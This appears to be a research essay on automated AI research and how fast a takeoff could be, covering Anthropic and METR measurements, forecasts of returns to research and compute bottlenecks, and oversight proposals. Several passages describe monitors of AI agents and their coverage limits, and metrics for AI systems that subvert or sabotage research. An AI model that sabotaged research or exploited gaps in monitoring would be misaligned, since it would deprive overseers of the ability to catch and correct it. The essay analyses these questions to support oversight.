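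Testing a model just before release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such testing with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. But a model that can do research or break into computers may be dangerous as soon as its developers start using it, and it might already have helped to build its successor before the release test.

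Apollo Research's scenario is strong evidence that a takeoff could surprise the public, but much weaker evidence that it could surprise the company, because employees in the scenario can see that research has sped up. They may still not discover particular abilities that nobody tested for until thousands of staff have used the model on real work for weeks.

### Why developers would probably look

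Companies have a strong commercial reason to look for improvements in their models. A laboratory that overlooked a large gain in coding ability would lose customers to a rival that found the same gain. Investors and staff also want to know about progress. A commercial developer seems very unlikely to leave a much better model untested for two years.

At least one developer noticed the recent acceleration within months and announced it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had reported in May that the company promised to publish more about how AI speeds up its work.

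Anthropic has since published figures on how much of its research AI leads, how well people and software oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. To produce the first figure, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The measure was sensitive enough to detect a rise in AI-led work from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but it relies on AI to judge how much of the work AI leads.

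Few of the agents' actions reach a person. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. One monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, go to a person. Both monitors look for dangerous actions rather than new abilities, so they aren't designed to flag an improvement that looks harmless.

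Automation could also help people oversee AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) note that AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, which makes it easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, whereas employees would rightly object to being monitored that way. If agents take over routine coding, researchers might have more time to supervise, though a company could just as easily use that time to go faster.

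The profit motive makes it unlikely that developers would overlook a valuable skill for years. This argument is weaker for abilities that no customer wants yet, such as fast learning by an agent in a simulated world. The profit motive also gives a company no reason to slow down when it finds something. Noticing the problem would not be enough, since people would still have to decide how to respond. Axios reports that Anthropic wants to work out how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions.

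### Metrics and thresholds

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for companies to track, because benchmark scores alone don't show how much research AI is doing. A model may score well on coding problems but fit badly into a company's daily work, and most benchmarks leave out parts of research such as choosing which idea to pursue. The metrics include how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process.

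Several of the metrics are meant to reveal what Chan and colleagues call the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Faster research widens the gap if reviewers can't keep up, and better monitoring tools narrow it. No single metric measures the gap directly. It would be a bad sign if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, though either trend alone might have an innocent explanation. Companies could also test whether their normal monitoring catches sabotage by directing an AI to sabotage an experiment.

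But Bodkin and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its automation metrics would lead it to limit its research. Insiders and outsiders can also interpret the same number very differently. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain its staff got from Mythos Preview would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and suggests that the gain Anthropic claimed, if it were real, would already come close to doubling the pace.

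Some company safety frameworks contain thresholds for self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reached the critical level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The speed criterion is hard to dispute, but a company that applied it would find out late. In three months at five times the 2024 pace, it would make fifteen months' worth of progress before it could be sure the model had reached the critical level.

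A threshold that gives earlier warning has to rely on less direct measures, such as a benchmark or a survey of staff, and may not track the real danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

### Outside evaluators and tests of understanding

An outside evaluator might notice what a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law requiring every frontier AI company to give such evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some outside evaluators. METR's October 2026 assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic shows that an outside group can examine more than a finished model. With enough access, evaluators could also close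 much of the gap between what a company knows and what the public knows.

But they would face the same amount of unread work as the employees. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest testing the people as well as the systems. In their *comprehension audits*, an independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it at short notice and without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. At least one person in the group would have to understand each important part. If nobody did, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until somebody could explain it.

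A small random sample would be enough to expose a widespread loss of understanding. If people can't explain a quarter of their projects, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99.$$

If the true figure is one project in twenty, auditors need 90 audits to reach the same confidence, so they would miss rarer failures unless they had some idea where to look.

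No company has tried these audits, and few people outside the leading laboratories know enough to carry them out. They would also miss a large part of the problem, because researchers would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can reliably do that. A team could pass by describing its code, data and experiments perfectly, even if the model had an ability that nobody had discovered. The audits are better suited to research agents, whose designs people can in principle read, than to an opaque search like the one Clune described.

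### A wait before the next model

Amodei's proposed legislation would also require a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater abilities to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This would give developers time to study the new model before it affected later ones. The restriction would apply inside the company, so it would cover the period of internal use that tests before public release miss.

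Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and may extend it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during that time. This research may reveal unexpected abilities in the model and help safety work catch up.

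The wait itself would delay progress only modestly, because researchers could carry on with the previous model in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

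The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

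If a model improves gradually, the wording of the rule may matter more than the number of days. The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater" abilities, so someone has to measure them first. In the 500-question test example, none of the 200 versions is significantly better than the one before, so a company could go from 20 per cent to 54 without having to wait. Lifland avoids this problem in the estimates by assuming that the rule covers every small improvement. A law could instead compare each new version with the last model that had completed a wait, rather than with the version before. This would detect the improvement within about 50 changes, provided the test still measured what was improving.

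## Whether self-improvement would speed up enough for a hard takeoff

Sixty days is a short wait at today's pace of AI research, but at ten times that pace, a company would make more than a year and a half of today's progress in the same time. The argument's sixth premise is that research will reach such speeds because each improvement in AI helps produce the next. This already happens to some extent, since AI does part of the work of developing new models. For a hard takeoff, the extra help from each improvement has to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

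### When each doubling takes less time

Let *S* be the level of a company's AI software, meaning everything except the hardware. Doubling *S* lets the same chips run twice as many equally good automated researchers. Let *I* be all the research effort the company has put in so far (in Bostrom's formula the letter stood for intelligence). A simple model connects the two:

$$S = I^r$$

The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when total effort doubles once.

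To double *S*, the company has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. With a fixed team of people, progress therefore slows down whatever *r* is. But automated researchers supply effort in proportion to *S*, so every time the software doubles, the effort available each month doubles too. Each doubling then takes

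$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| Returns (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14.5 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
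| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

When *r* is above 1, research labour grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* stayed above 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about nine months for *r* = 1.2. That can't happen, because even the best possible algorithm needs some computation to train a capable system. As software gets close to that limit, improvements become harder to find, *r* drops below 1 and progress slows. The size of an explosion depends on how far away the limit is.

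Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. Suppose software has been doubling every three months, and automation suddenly makes research eight times as fast, but *r* is only 0.7. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and after seven of them the pace is back to one every three months. Those seven doublings still take less than eight months, compared with 21 at the old pace. Showing that *r* is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process, but not a year of very fast progress.

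### Forethought's forecast

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of total research effort. For example, if software doubled every six months and total effort every eight, *r* would be 8/6, or about 1.3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how fast software efficiency improves. The computation needed to run an image-recognition program of fixed quality halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. For training language models, the halving time is about 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of given ability has halved roughly every 3.6 months since late 2021, though some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought estimates that software efficiency overall doubles about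 every six months. It estimates the growth in research effort from the number of human researchers, and concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than effort.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. It puts the chance that progress will accelerate once AI does all the research at about 60 per cent.

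Historical estimates of *r* may be too high. Developers made these software gains while also buying far more computing power, and some of the biggest gains, such as the Transformer's, grew with scale. The same ideas would have produced smaller gains on fixed hardware. The estimates may also be too low, because efficiency figures miss most new abilities. For example, ChatGPT was much better at holding a useful conversation than the model it came from, but no measure of computation saved would show that improvement. Forethought thinks such gains may matter more than efficiency. Because the median estimate is so close to 1, a modest correction in either direction would change the answer.

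The forecast also depends on how much research speeds up when it is first fully automated. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It expects software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because computing power for experiments stays the same and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Five AI researchers in a survey it cites guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast.

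The limit on efficiency gains is the most speculative part. Forethought estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and guesses that further gains could bring the total to between 6 and 16 powers of ten. In its model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.

Values in the middle of these ranges produce less explosive growth than the formula alone. Software that had been doubling every three months would at first double every 11 days. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, the doublings get shorter until the seventh, which takes about eight days. By then *r* has fallen below 1, and the doublings start to lengthen. The software doubles 18 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before. The acceleration lasts only about two months, so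 most of the speed comes from the initial jump. This calculation leaves out Forethought's penalty for adding more researchers in parallel, which softens both the acceleration and the slowdown.

Forethought ran its model many times with values drawn from the full ranges. It found about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a major new paradigm.

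Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, an early reasoning model. Forethought uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate six more years of progress, in which a company might go from 30,000 automated experts to 30 million systems that are much more capable and think four times as fast. Even half that progress within four months, starting from systems that match the best researchers, would probably qualify as a hard takeoff.

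These odds apply only once AI has taken over all of the research, so years of partial automation could come first. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to understand or check the results, and the main version of its estimate leaves out the time needed to retrain models. The assumption of fixed hardware, however, lowers the odds, because companies would presumably keep buying chips. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

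### A million researchers and one data centre

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A company that went from a thousand researchers to a million without buying hardware would have a very long queue for its data centre. Economists describe how far one input can make up for a shortage of another with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

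$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose that the weights are equal and all three quantities start at 1. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and the pace can never exceed

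$$Y_{\max} = 0.5^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 30 times | no ceiling |

At ρ = −1, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could at most double the pace of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would end early. At that value, research could go at most about six times as fast as it does today.

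Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, research slows when either runs short. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the past decade, so how far companies shifted towards it should show how well one replaces the other. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

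Whitfill and Wu's two ways of counting gave opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means there is no ceiling. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, and such experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

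If σ is below 1, software can explode only if each discovery makes the next one proportionally easier to find. But then even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The second way of counting therefore nearly rules out an explosion on fixed hardware.

Neither estimate is solid enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, but the study is meant to measure how companies adjust that number. The first estimate has its own problem. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models should have made little difference, but it reversed the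 result.

Forethought argues that better algorithms would relieve part of the shortage, because doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought answers that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run far fewer of those experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

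That is good evidence against a very strict limit. But companies also hired many more researchers and bought far more computing power over those ten years, so this evidence does not show what would happen if hardware stayed fixed. Small experiments can also miss valuable ideas, as they might have missed Chinchilla scaling.

Forethought's doubts about the economic estimates are more persuasive. Economists typically observe labour varying by a factor of about two relative to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A developer also needs only one approach to succeed, such as better data, better tools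 around the model or better-designed experiments, and some of these use little computing power.

Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the shortage of computing power hardly matters until AI systems supply about 100,000 times as much labour as people do. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. Effective training compute combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently the software uses it.

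### What Anthropic and METR measured in 2026

No company has fully automated its research. Anthropic rated each kind of task in its own research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August. IT之家 adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

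The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. It could be lower if Claude's share is mostly easy tasks that weren't delaying the research.

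In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A reader discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR considered an extreme case in which engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code strictly requires some of that work. Even instant coding could then only double their output, so an eightfold rise suggests that people are skipping steps, automating the other work as well, or producing less valuable code.

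Claude's results are best where someone has set a clear goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers over about a week. The agents used 800 hours of working time in total and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

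Skill at choosing the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The best model from five months earlier scored 51 per cent. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures show that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

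Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for its use of a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

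Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to be around 40 times as productive to double the overall pace. Redwood Research guesses that making their labour about five times as fast would be enough, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model would put the figure near eight. This repeats the argument over computing power, because if 40 times the labour only doubles progress, something other than labour is holding research back.

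METR tried to avoid this conversion by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, so the near-doubling is not yet an industry-wide trend. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies fit their models more closely to the benchmarks.

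Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the public evidence also concerns well-specified tasks, which AI learns most easily. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

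Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-caused doubling of the pace of research as a threshold. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

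Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has now crossed that threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd extends Anthropic's figures on AI-led work and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

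We can't yet tell from the data whether the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with *r* = 0.7, as in the example where research speeds up eightfold and then slows down. It could also come from something other than automated research. For example, the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, when AI was doing very little AI research. We could conclude that *r* is above 1 only if the pace kept rising without faster growth in hardware or another such change in training methods.

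### Takeoffs lasting years, months or weeks

Experts already disagreed before these measurements about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop. Some regarded AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The question is difficult partly because people have different kinds of takeoff in mind. The table gives a judgement about three of them.

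| Route | Length of takeoff | Assumption that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research agents in large laboratories | Probably years, possibly months | How far extra labour can replace experiments |
| Open-ended search | Months, or years if the system can't do research | Whether the system it finds can take over AI research |
| A new learning algorithm that needs little computing power | Weeks to months | Whether the first working version is already cheap to train |

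Research agents are the only route with much evidence behind it. Their takeoff has a long early stage in which AI does a growing share of the work and people do the rest. If progress continues like this, the whole process would take years. After full automation it could move much faster, and how much faster depends heavily on the value of ρ. At the ceiling of four times today's pace, a company would need nine months to make three years of software progress. At 32 times, it would need about five weeks, though months-long training runs would lengthen that considerably. A takeoff over months is therefore possible by this route if computing power is only a weak constraint, but a takeoff over weeks is unlikely as long as leading models take a few months to train.

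Anthropic describes a future in which people keep choosing the research directions and AI does nearly everything else. Research would then go no faster than people could choose directions and judge results, so progress might be fast but not runaway. The company also considers a future in which the trend stalls, but thinks this unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off. According to The Decoder's summary, in Anthropic's most extreme scenario AI designs its own successors and only computing power limits the pace.

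An open-ended search starts without the feedback loop, because the outer algorithm doesn't improve when the agents it produces do. The hardware therefore limits the search effort, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The search also consists almost entirely of experiments, so it depends more on computing power than does a research agent that can think before experimenting. It might run for years with little result.

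If the search finds a general learner that can master AI research, the hardware that was training thousands of candidates could run roughly as many copies of that learner, and the company would soon have thousands of automated researchers. The company would skip most of the slow early stage that research agents are going through now, and a takeoff of months would be plausible even with modest values of *r*. If the learner were good only at surviving in its simulated world, people would have to work out how to use it, which could take years.

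A takeoff lasting weeks is realistic only with a new algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, which would reach adult human ability in about two weeks on perhaps ten data-centre chips. A company with 100,000 such chips could run 10,000 of these training runs at once, so limited computing power would hardly slow it down. Forethought's forecast does not rule this case out, because it excludes major new paradigms. If little research then remained, as Byrnes also expects, the takeoff might need only a few rounds of training. Even a low *r* would not prevent it, because most of the improvement would come from running the new algorithm longer and on more chips.

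No such algorithm exists yet. If the first version instead needed a whole data centre, as Greenblatt thinks it might, the company could run only one full-size experiment at a time. The takeoff would then last about as long as it took to reduce the computing power the algorithm needs, probably months and possibly years.
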